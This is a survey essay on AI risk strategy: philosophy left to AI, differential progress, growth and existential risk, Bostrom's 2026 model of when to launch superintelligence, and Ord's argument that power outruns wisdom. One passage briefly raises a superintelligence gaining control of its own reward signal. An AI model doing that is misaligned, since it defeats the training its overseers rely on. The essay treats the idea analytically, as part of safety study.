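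Bostrom used "capacity" to mean people and money that can be redirected. He wanted a network of donors who understood existential risk, and he would have given up some early technical progress to fill the field with people who cared about safety and the truth. They would also need to be willing to abandon their own work for a safer design. He imagined a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on an AI when someone discovers that a completely different design would be a bit safer. Its leaders may abandon the work, or they may look for reasons to doubt the discovery. Bostrom admitted that it is hard to build an institution that will sacrifice itself because of a speculative argument.

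This programme is much narrower than a call for more philosophy. It supports an economist who studies arms races but not a philosopher of time. Tomasik, by contrast, thought many kinds of philosophical reflection were useful because they make people wiser in general.

A reader quoted in *Superintelligence 29* questioned the preference for work that helps in nearly every scenario. Suppose one project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 8 of harm, and another is certain to do 0.8 units of good. The first does more good on average, 1 unit compared with 0.8, so anyone who wants the best expected result should choose it. The reader suggested a defence that Bostrom had not given: people tend to overestimate the good their projects will do and underestimate the harm. If the first project's good outcome is really worth 7 units, the project does 0.5 units of harm on average. Someone who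 distrusts their own estimates therefore has a reason to prefer the safer project.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, rejected the idea of a deadline. In an interview that the guide reproduces, he compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years but can't usefully be worked on yet. One reader found this reasonable for technical work but objected that a crowded Mars would be easy to see, whereas people might not notice when AI safety becomes possible to study, or it might become possible only after it was needed. Ng's estimate of the date is also much less convincing now. By March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within ten years.

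### Leaving the philosophy to the AI

Bostrom took seriously the possibility that better minds could take over ethics as well as metaphysics. He thought it very likely that people today are still making grave moral mistakes, because no moral theory had the support of most philosophers and earlier generations had found slavery and public torture acceptable. Locking current moral convictions into a machine would make those mistakes permanent.

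Bostrom's alternative was indirect normativity, in which the makers give the AI a description of how to find out what is good, rather than telling it directly, and let it do most of the thinking. In Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known version, the AI would try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more carefully and had developed further together. It would act only where it could predict those wishes with some confidence and where they broadly agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to impose one.

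The proposal is also politically attractive because it gives people with opposing values less reason to fight over who builds the machine. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept it, because each expects that better-informed people would agree with him.

This weakens the third step of the original argument considerably, since the makers no longer need to know whether hedonism is true or how to count copies of a happy brain. They still have to make some philosophical decisions themselves:

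- They must decide whose wishes count. Including animals, or people who have died, could change the result.
- They must specify what it means for a person to think better without becoming someone else.
- The AI needs a decision theory to use while it looks for the right one. If the temporary theory is bad enough, it may do something irreversible during the search.
- Someone must decide whether humans can inspect the plan before the AI carries it out. Bostrom favoured letting a reviewer see a forecast and veto it a few times, but he worried that the losing side would stop cooperating once it knew the verdict.

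Dai's objection concerns the AI's own thinking. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) starts from the claim that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for humans. Dai had at first seen only three ways to get them. People could solve the important problems themselves and program the solutions into the AI. They could solve metaphilosophy, that is, understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program in the method. Or the AI could learn to do philosophy from humans or from simulations of them.

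Dai later added two more possibilities to his original three. Everyone could agree to stop technological progress after AI but before settling space, and use the time to think, an idea close to Ord's Long Reflection. Or users could keep control of their AIs, and enough of them could care about philosophy to keep the question open until someone answers it. One reader of an earlier version distrusted any claim outside mathematics to have listed every way something could happen, and the fact that the list grew from three to five supports him. But each of the five is difficult, and Dai treated the problem as a reason for concern about AI separate from the danger of a machine that disobeys.

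The comparison with mathematics explains why he thought metaphilosophy was so important. When an AI produces a proof, people can check each step, or have a simple program check it, even if they could not have found the proof themselves. Nobody has a similar procedure for checking an argument about the moral importance of future generations. Developers who train an AI on human judgements may therefore teach it to write convincing arguments rather than to find true conclusions.

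Suppose slave owners in 1750 had trained an AI to reason about ethics and marked down every answer they found absurd. It would probably have learned to defend slavery skilfully. Participants in a Forethought discussion about handing important decisions to AI raised the same concern about the present, that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. They also asked whether people could recognise an AI that was superhuman at philosophy. One idea was to run AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or principles for forming beliefs, and see whether they converge. According to Forethought, Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate their own reasoning as well as this plan requires. Agreement would also be weak evidence if the AIs had all learned from the same texts.

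Others are more hopeful that AI could do good philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog thought this reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, while accepting that people generally cannot verify philosophical answers and calling that the biggest part of the challenge. Humans face the same difficulty, yet some have reasoned their way to conclusions that their society rejected. An AI trained on their work might learn how they did it.

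Perhaps there is no correct way to do philosophy, any more than there is a correct favourite food. That would remove the fear that an AI will miss the truth, but it would not make delegating philosophy to it safe. If reasonable methods lead to different conclusions and none is right, the conclusion depends on the method, and people would have to choose one before handing the work over. A superintelligence could not choose for them without already using some method.

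### Whether philosophers can finish in time

If people must answer at least some questions themselves, philosophy's record is discouraging. David Chalmers argued in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) that philosophers have converged far less on the truth about their big questions than scientists have on theirs. He granted that they have made other kinds of progress, such as understanding the possible positions much better and learning which arguments for them fail.

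Ethics and decision theory, the two subjects that Muehlhauser and Salamon thought most urgent in 2012, were still a long way from consensus eight years later. About 1,800 philosophers took part in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget. In ethics, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent towards deontology and 31 per cent towards consequentialism, and they could choose more than one. Respondents were also divided on Newcomb's problem, a standard test of decision theory in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. In the survey, 39 per cent would take both boxes and 31 per cent only the closed one.

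Muehlhauser answered this pessimism in a 2013 post for MIRI, arguing that philosophical problems can turn into mathematics and then into engineering. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and programmers then wrote software to do it. Chalmers also noted that when philosophers begin to agree on a subject, it often becomes a separate science, as physics and psychology did, so the questions still called philosophical are the ones they have not agreed on.

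The example of causation gives hope that philosophical problems can be solved, but less hope that they can be solved by a deadline. The causal problem took centuries, and nobody in 1750 could have said when it would be solved. It turned into mathematics because people could state what success would look like. That seems achievable for parts of decision theory, where one can write down a problem and calculate how well different agents do, but it is harder to imagine for the question of which beings matter morally.

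One reader in the 2015 discussion thought philosophy lagged so far behind that a world dictator who wanted to reduce existential risk should slow all of science until philosophers caught up. Bostrom drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, and wanted to leave philosophers fewer questions to answer before the transition because they are slow.

### A century of progress in ten years

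In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. This changes the debate because they expect the time available to shrink just when the difficult decisions arrive. They estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which AI uses it about 10-fold. If both trends lasted until AI did as much research as humans, AI's research effort would go on growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for human research effort.

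They illustrated such a decade by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

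People would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared this to a century of normal technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They also expected research to accelerate unevenly. Mathematics and computer science would advance fastest, since researchers can do them by reasoning or simulation, while drug development would have to wait for slow experiments. This strengthens Bostrom's case for postponing most pure mathematics. Philosophy may lag even though it needs no laboratory, because progress there depends on telling good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Developers have less commercial reason to work on that than on computer code, which can be checked with tests.

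Much depends on the size of this difference. Suppose a dangerous technology is 40 years away at the present pace, and the philosophical work needed to govern it will take 30 years, so the work will be finished ten years early. Now suppose that in year 10 AI begins to speed up technology tenfold. The remaining 30 years of development take 3, so the technology arrives in year 13. If philosophy continues at its old pace, the work is finished 17 years late. If AI speeds up philosophy fivefold, the remaining 20 years of work take 4, and the work is finished one year late. If AI speeds it up tenfold, the work is finished one year early.

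MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that people cannot just solve alignment and leave everything else to a superintelligence that shares their aims, because some challenges will arrive before it does and some solutions are possible only beforehand. One of their examples is an agreement to share power, which is presumably easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Bostrom had used similar reasoning in 2014 when he suggested that companies promise to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with all of humanity. The promise costs a company almost nothing while it is very unlikely to earn that much.

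Their list of challenges also shows how the early questions have changed. They worry about who will control superintelligence, who will own resources in space, what rights digital beings should have and whether AI will improve or distort what society believes. Their main examples leave out decision theory but include value theory, in a more practical form than the earlier question of which final goal programmers should give a machine. If digital minds can have interests, lawmakers will have to decide whether a million identical copies of one mind count a million times, which will matter to owners who can make copies cheaply.

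Developers also didn't have to write a complete theory of value before building capable AI. Language models picked up a good deal about human values from human writing, and companies then used people's judgements to adjust the models' behaviour. Much of that adjustment relied on reinforcement learning, a family of methods that Bostrom had thought unpromising for giving a superintelligence values, because a clever enough system may find a way to control its own reward. He was writing about systems far beyond human ability, so the success of today's methods doesn't refute him. But it does show that developers didn't need the philosophy to build the first several generations of useful machines, so they had little reason to pay for it.

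Metaphilosophy has held up best as a concern. In an interview with Forethought, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether people must solve it before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of the leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether a good future needs philosophers to converge or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions can let people live together without agreeing on ethics, as religious toleration did, but they work less well when a decision is irreversible and applies to everyone.

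The interview also covered "illegible problems", important issues that almost nobody has noticed. Dai had written in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow an AI's release while a safety problem they understand remains open, but may well allow it if the only open problems are ones they don't understand. Solving the problems they understand can therefore do harm by removing the only obstacle to release.

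Suppose leaders understand problem A, which researchers will solve in ten years, and have never heard of problem B, which will take twelve. They wait for A to be solved, release an AI in year 10, and run it for two years with B unsolved. If extra funding brings the solution to A forward to year 6, the dangerous period grows to six years. Dai therefore preferred work on the neglected problems, or on explaining them well enough that leaders would wait. His conclusion depends on leaders refusing to release an AI with a known flaw. If they would release it anyway, solving A early makes it safer.

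## Whether relative speed matters more than overall speed

A simpler alternative to reordering research is to speed up progress of every kind, because past progress has made life better. Paul Christiano answered this argument in his 2014 post on progress and prosperity. He did not dispute that past progress had improved life, and he thought the benefits of faster progress for people living in the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, were real and probably outweighed other considerations. He disagreed about the much longer period after that.

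Christiano began by explaining that progress and welfare have gone together because better technology improves people's lives immediately and helps them develop still better technology. But this cannot continue indefinitely. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year becomes about 10⁸⁶ times larger in 10,000 years, and there are far fewer atoms than that in the galaxy. He cited a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that even much slower growth reaches absurd levels within a small part of the Sun's remaining lifetime. Progress must therefore slow almost to a stop while most of humanity's possible future still lies ahead. People born after that will have much the same technology whether or not their ancestors hurried. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century far more pleasant, but in Christiano's view the same events would then have followed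 100 years sooner.

Faster progress could still benefit distant generations if it made humanity more likely to survive. Christiano doubted this because people create almost all the problems that could permanently change the future. Faster technological progress makes people better at coping with such problems, but it also brings the problems forward at almost the same rate. He concluded that the overall speed of progress matters much less than how fast people learn to handle dangers relative to how fast they create them. He considered differential intellectual progress about ten times as important as intellectual progress in general. He found this conclusion painful because slower growth would harm people alive today and their children.

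### Threats that keep their own timetable

One reader objected that the timing of some dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile aliens, does not depend on human technology. Whether people survived one might depend on how advanced they were when it came. Christiano put the combined risk from such events at less than 0.01 per cent a year. The reader replied that this is not small, because a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent adds up to about 10 per cent over 1,000 years, and he expected progress to continue for many thousands of years.

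Christiano answered that the value of faster progress does not depend on how long humanity takes to become safe. If humanity becomes safe from asteroids one year sooner, it avoids one year of asteroid risk. A one-year speed-up therefore raises the chance of survival by at most 0.01 percentage points. A project that cut the risk from a new technology by a tenth of a percentage point would do ten times as much. He added that reducing next year's natural risk by 1 per cent would achieve about as much as making the whole world progress 1 per cent faster for a year. Reducing that risk directly should be much cheaper, since the world spends so little on preventing natural catastrophes.

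The reader's better argument was that people have often managed to speed up progress, whereas he knew of no clear case in which an extra effort to steer it had worked. He also doubted that anyone could tell which direction was better. Christiano pointed to efforts to improve institutions, human cognition and decision-making, which he thought had succeeded in the past. Another commenter accepted that differential progress was probably ten times as important but said that an unusually good opportunity to fight poverty might make up the difference. Christiano's argument shows which kind of change is more valuable per unit, but it doesn't establish which project achieves the most for its cost.

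### Power and wisdom in a simple model

A model with invented numbers illustrates his reasoning. Technological power starts at 20 and rises by 4 points a year. At 100, it becomes possible to build something that could destroy civilisation. Wisdom, meaning the ability to handle such a thing, starts at 30 and rises by 2 points a year. When power reaches 100 after 20 years, wisdom is at 70.

| Assumption | Power gained a year | Wisdom gained a year | Years until danger | Wisdom on arrival |
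|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 2 | 20 | 70 |
| Everything goes twice as fast | 8 | 4 | 10 | 70 |
| Wisdom alone speeds up | 4 | 3 | 20 | 90 |
| Power alone slows down | 2 | 2 | 40 | 110 |
| Power slows down and holds wisdom back | 2 | 1.5 | 40 | 90 |

When the two rates are independent, wisdom on arrival is

30 + 80 × (wisdom's rate ÷ power's rate).

In its simplest form, Christiano's claim is that doubling the growth rates of both wisdom and power leaves their ratio unchanged, so society reaches the danger sooner and is no better prepared. Faster growth in wisdom or slower growth in power would improve the result.

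The last row of the table drops the assumption that wisdom grows independently of power. Technology helps people become wiser, for instance through printing and the internet, so slowing technology may also slow the growth of wisdom. Suppose wisdom gains 1 point a year from the passage of time, plus a quarter of whatever power gains. Halving power's rate then reduces wisdom's rate from 2 to 1.5. Society is still better prepared than in the starting case, with 90 points instead of 70, but the improvement is half what it would be if wisdom grew independently.

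### The danger of waiting and the danger of arriving

The model so far assumes that the extra years add no risk of their own. Suppose humanity also faces a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year from other causes, such as nuclear war or an asteroid. Over 20 years this adds up to about 2 per cent, and over 40 years to about 3.9 per cent. Halving the speed of power therefore lowers the chance of surviving until the new technology arrives by nearly 2 percentage points.

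This background danger is a state risk in Bostrom's sense, and the danger from the new technology itself is a step risk. Going faster reduces a state risk but not necessarily a step risk. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. A map would help more, but it takes time to make.

Suppose the step risk is 10 per cent if society arrives after 20 years with 70 points of wisdom. The slower path, which takes 40 years, adds 20 years of background risk, so it gives a better chance of survival only if the extra wisdom brings the step risk below about 8.2 per cent. If the background risk is only 0.01 per cent a year, close to Christiano's upper estimate for natural threats and alien contact, reducing the step risk to 9.8 per cent is enough.

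Damon Binder formalised this trade-off in 2021. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time for the transition is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. For example, if the chance of surviving the transition is 90 per cent and safety work adds half a percentage point a year, the proportional improvement is about 0.56 per cent a year. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting another year is worthwhile. Once the proportional improvement falls below about 0.1 per cent a year, further waiting adds more risk than it removes.

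State risks can come from technology. Existing nuclear weapons remain dangerous every year even if nobody invents anything else. Slowing all technology would prolong exposure to them and might delay whatever could reduce the danger. Slowing one dangerous line of research avoids much of this problem if defensive work continues.

### Whether wisdom comes from growth or from time

Tomasik's thought experiment about the Middle Ages concerns the part of wisdom that grows only with time. In the model where wisdom depends partly on technology, wisdom on arrival is 50 + 80 ÷ the rate at which power grows. The 50 points are the 30 that society starts with plus 20 that it gains from technological progress at any speed. The rest accumulates over the years, so medieval people who rushed to the edge of general AI would have the 50 points but very little of the rest.

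In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik asked whether the benefits of economic growth come from how rich a society is or from how fast it is getting richer. He thought a richer world would clearly be more reflective. But if AI arrives when the economy reaches a certain size, the world will be equally rich at that point however fast it grew. Faster growth would then help only if it brought more wisdom for each step of growth. He compared slow economic growth to the slow formation of a crystal, which leaves fewer defects.

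The advice could reverse depending on how technological progress affects wisdom. If all wisdom came from technological progress, at half a point for every point of power, society in the model would arrive with 70 points of wisdom at any speed. If faster growth made people so much more cooperative that wisdom grew four times as fast when power grew twice as fast, doubling the speed would raise the result to 110 points, and halving it would lower the result to 50.

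The view that growth itself helps has some support. Tomasik had heard that the investor Peter Thiel thinks growth encourages cooperation, because everyone can gain at once, whereas in a stagnant economy one person's gain is more often another's loss. Shulman noted that prosperity and rising incomes go together with stable democracy, peace and more liberal values. Neither point is enough to justify speeding up growth. If the economy grows twice as fast but tolerance improves only 50 per cent faster, people will be less tolerant when they reach any given level of technology than if growth had been slower.

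Tomasik also questioned whether economic growth is a good measure of progress in AI. A cold war between China and the United States could slow both economies while their governments poured money into military research, so slower growth would bring dangerous technology sooner. He quoted a LessWrong commenter who thought the world would be much better off with high growth and total peace than with slow growth and conflict. This is a strong objection to using general economic policy to control the speed of AI. It is another reason to care about relative speed, since an arms race changes the kind of progress people make as well as the amount.

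### Growth as a way out of danger

Some economists have argued that faster growth could make humanity safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) treats safety as a luxury, meaning that people become willing to spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer, because another dollar of spending adds less to their happiness while staying alive remains valuable. In his model, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can raise the risk in the near term but shorten this period, and so improve the chance of long-run survival.

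Suppose the dangerous period lasts until incomes have quadrupled, and carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. At 2 per cent growth it lasts 70 years, and the total risk is about 13 per cent. At 4 per cent growth it lasts 35 years, and the total risk is about 7 per cent. In this invented example, the whole danger is a state risk, which builds up the longer the period lasts. If the danger came from each new invention instead, faster growth would bring the same inventions in half the time and leave the total risk unchanged.

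Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell developed the argument in a 2024 version of the paper. They gave two reasons to expect acceleration to lower the total risk. It reduces the time spent at each level of technology, and it motivates people to give up more consumption for safety. Under good policy, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls. But protection against global catastrophe is a public good, so if governments each wait for the others to fund it, a rich world may remain in danger much longer than it would under an optimal plan.

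These models are consistent with Christiano's claim about ratios, but they weaken the assumption that overall growth does not affect the balance between creating dangers and controlling them. In the models, extra wealth leads people to do more protective work, which changes that balance. If a richer population reliably buys more safety, a general speed-up may bring some of the benefit that Christiano expected only from targeted efforts.

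In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what happens to the end of humanity's history when people bring progress forward. Suppose the coming year would be worth 10 units of value, and a year at the highest level humanity will reach is worth 1,000. If people advance everything by a year and humanity still ends on the same date, they lose the year worth 10 and gain an extra year worth 1,000, for a net gain of 990. If the end also comes a year earlier, they lose the year worth 10 and gain nothing.

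A reader had raised the favourable half of this argument in the discussion of Christiano's post, that a faster start would give humanity an extra year in a far better world. Ord showed how completely the result depends on what causes humanity's end. Faster invention will not bring forward the death of the Sun, but it might bring forward an engineered pandemic. He concluded that too little is known about this connection to treat advancing progress as clearly good, and that people should either study it or concentrate on advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. His argument supports Christiano's preference for relative speed but adds no evidence that anyone can reliably change relative speeds.

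### Bostrom counts the people now alive

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom returned to the timing of superintelligence, partly in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replied that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thought a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compared building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

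The comparison depends on which people count. Bostrom adopted a person-affecting perspective, which here means considering only the interests of people who already exist. He also set aside digital minds, alien civilisations and other subjects that most people would find exotic. He measured people's interests mainly by the length and quality of their lives.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine reduces everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

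(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended life only from 40 remaining years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, described Bostrom's position as accepting a "non-zero chance" of human extinction, which hardly conveys how large some of the acceptable risks are.

Bostrom then allowed people to wait while researchers make AI safer. The chance of catastrophe at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best waiting time is

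t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. With a 20 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is only about eight months. The table gives other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one correction. The paper prints 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, but a reader who reprogrammed the model found that its own formula gives 31.4.

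| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

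Long waits are best when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If safety improves very quickly, researchers soon finish most of the useful work. If it hardly improves at all, people die during the wait in exchange for very little added safety.

Some results depend on how people value their remaining years. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, the basic model favours an immediate launch. If people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29.1 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best again. If people are also moderately averse to gambling with their lives, the best wait is 4.4 years. These assumptions are all reasonable and none of them changes the technology, so the exact dates deserve little confidence. Bostrom advised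 readers not to fixate on the numbers.

### Fast development and a late pause

The paper draws its practical idea from a more detailed model, which separates the time before this kind of AI exists from any pause between building and deploying it. Bostrom expected safety research to go much faster once researchers could study the finished system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then by 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. With a 50 per cent initial risk, the best pause was between 11 and 16 months in six of the eight scenarios.

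If people could also change when the system arrived, speeding up its arrival was often best. In one scenario, AI is ten years away, the initial risk is 20 per cent and safety improves by 5 per cent a year before AI arrives. The best plan is to build the system immediately, then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it, 8.7 years earlier than expected. Bostrom summed up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

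This plan also relies on relative speed. During the pause, deployment stops while safety research continues, so safety gains on capability. The plan differs from earlier advice because Bostrom expected a year of safety work to be most productive near the end. This is plausible for faults that appear only in the finished system, but less convincing for treaties and moral questions, since a laboratory does not make governments negotiate faster just by owning a finished superintelligence.

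Bostrom also considered safety tests that developers could use to decide whether to launch or continue working. These tests help only if developers are willing to act on a bad result. In one scenario, tests lengthened the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduced the average risk at launch from about 15 per cent to 11.5. In another, they shortened the pause because systems that kept passing could launch sooner.

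Bostrom recognised that people would not all want the same launch date. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy young person does, and may not live to see a later one. He thought the best date would probably move earlier if governments gave extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend.

### How much the choice of people matters

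In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, mainly for its help against other dangerous technologies. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk, because so many people might live in the future. His 2026 paper does not simply reverse his earlier position, because it addresses a different question about the interests of people now alive. He left the analysis for humanity as a whole to possible later work.

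In 2013 Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, delaying superintelligence by a year would lose about 62 million lives, even if it would have saved everyone. By the 2013 standard, a reduction in existential risk of less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify that delay.

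Binder's trade-off shows, without using such large numbers, that the best launch date depends on whose interests are counted. For people now alive, each year of waiting carries about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying. For humanity's survival, it adds only the chance that something else causes a catastrophe in that year. Bostrom found a best wait of eight months for a 20 per cent initial risk and 10 per cent yearly safety progress. With the same figures and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait for humanity's survival is about 29 years, by which time the risk at launch is below 1 per cent. With a background risk of 0.01 per cent a year, the best wait is about 51 years. These results assume that safety research can keep up the same pace for decades, which Bostrom doubted.

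In 2014, Christiano accepted that faster progress might be the most important consideration for people living in the next century. But he gave nearly as much weight to future people as to those now alive, so he and Bostrom can agree about much of the arithmetic and still give opposite advice.

### Objections to the 2026 paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objected strongly to Bostrom's leaving future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thought the paper's stated limits would let Bostrom publish arguments for rushing ahead and then deny that he was recommending it. Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, only that it might be part of a more complete view. But critics pointed out that the paper does not repeat this qualification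 each time it compares superintelligence to surgery, and Häggström feared that policymakers would take its conclusions literally.

A reader tested how much the conclusions depend on pure self-interest by supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to improve the prospects of future generations. With a 20 per cent initial risk and 10 per cent yearly safety progress, the launch then moves from 8 months away to 11 years. Average life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the chance of extinction at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6 by Bostrom's formula. This is a strong objection to using the original dates as advice, because even mild concern for the future changes them a great deal. Readers disagreed about how much people would sacrifice. Some cited falling birth rates and people's spending habits as signs that they care mostly about those already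 alive. Others replied that almost any politician would be horrified by human extinction, even if everyone now alive could live out a happy life.

Häggström also thought Bostrom had put well-being above what people want. A person may refuse to accept a large risk of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year life, even if the calculation favours accepting it. Bostrom's model for risk aversion covers part of this, but not the person's objection to someone else taking the gamble on their behalf. Surgery normally requires the patient's consent, and Häggström wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence. He was troubled that Bostrom did not mention consent. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that someone can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That answers the charge that the calculation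 is illegitimate, but does not settle who has the authority to make the choice.

Other readers asked why the main comparison did not give more weight to ways of extending life without superintelligence, such as ordinary medical research or preserving bodies at very low temperatures. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer. In one of his examples, if the rate of decline with age were about to fall by 90 per cent, 50 years of additional safety research would expose people to no more risk of death than about 10 years do now. Ageing research could therefore count as differential progress, since it would make waiting less risky for people now alive.

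Bostrom also worried that attempts to pause could go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, drive research into military programmes, build up a computing overhang, or become a permanent ban. He found it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead for safety work, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he put that lead at only a few months, while under many of his models the pause should last a year or more. Developers who rush towards superintelligence expecting to pause at the end may therefore be unable to pause for long enough unless their rivals agree, and the race could make that agreement harder to reach.

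## Ord's account of power outrunning wisdom

Rivals who cannot agree to slow down are one example of a weakness that Toby Ord sees in humanity as a whole. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argued that people have acquired the power to destroy their entire future without the wisdom to avoid doing so. He called the period since 1945 "the precipice" and pictured humanity edging along a narrow ledge above a steep drop, with safer country ahead. His argument has six steps:

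1. Over about 200,000 years, people accumulated power by passing innovations from one generation to the next.
2. With nuclear weapons, that power became great enough to threaten humanity's whole future.
3. Humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all".
4. As the gap between power and wisdom widens, existential risk rises.
5. Humanity cannot survive a high risk for long, so over the next few centuries it will either make itself safe or, in all likelihood, lose its future.
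6. People should therefore reduce the present dangers and build a society that keeps risk low.

In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, an essay for the website Edge, Ord (2020) explained the first step, the growth of human power. A single early human was no more remarkable than a lion or a gazelle, but humans could cooperate across generations. About 100 billion people have added to what their ancestors left them, and farming, the scientific revolution and industry each sped up this growth. Ord was not certain that nuclear weapons could end humanity, and guessed that people would survive even a full-scale nuclear war, but the second step requires only that such an end first became plausible in 1945.

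The fourth step needs a further assumption, because power includes the power to protect. The same biology can help people design a virus or a vaccine. A wider gap therefore raises existential risk only if destructive power grows faster than protective power and people fail to restrain its use. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord agreed that the benefits of technology have far exceeded its everyday harms, as rising life expectancy and incomes show. He was concerned about rare and extreme events, because there have been too few generations of rapid progress to reveal how bad these can be.

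The fifth step depends on how the risk changes. Ord put existential risk at about one in six for this century. If it stayed at that level, humanity would have a 58 per cent chance of surviving three centuries and a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten. If it doubled every century, the chance of surviving three centuries would be about 19 per cent. Ord expects the risk to keep rising without decisive action, in which case humanity's fate is likely to be decided within a few centuries. If the risk stays high but doesn't rise, that could take longer.

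### What Ord took from Sagan and Parfit

Ord credited the contrast between power and wisdom to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In 1983 Sagan and his colleagues studied the possibility of a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises above the clouds, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes a later passage in which Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and soon afterwards the means to destroy themselves. Some limit what their members may do and survive this "time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought humanity would surely destroy itself if it kept accumulating "only power and not wisdom".

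Derek Parfit, who later supervised Ord's doctoral thesis, explained why the stakes are so high by comparing three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. Most people would say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Ord thought the journalist Jonathan Schell had been the first to make this distinction, in *The Fate of the Earth*.

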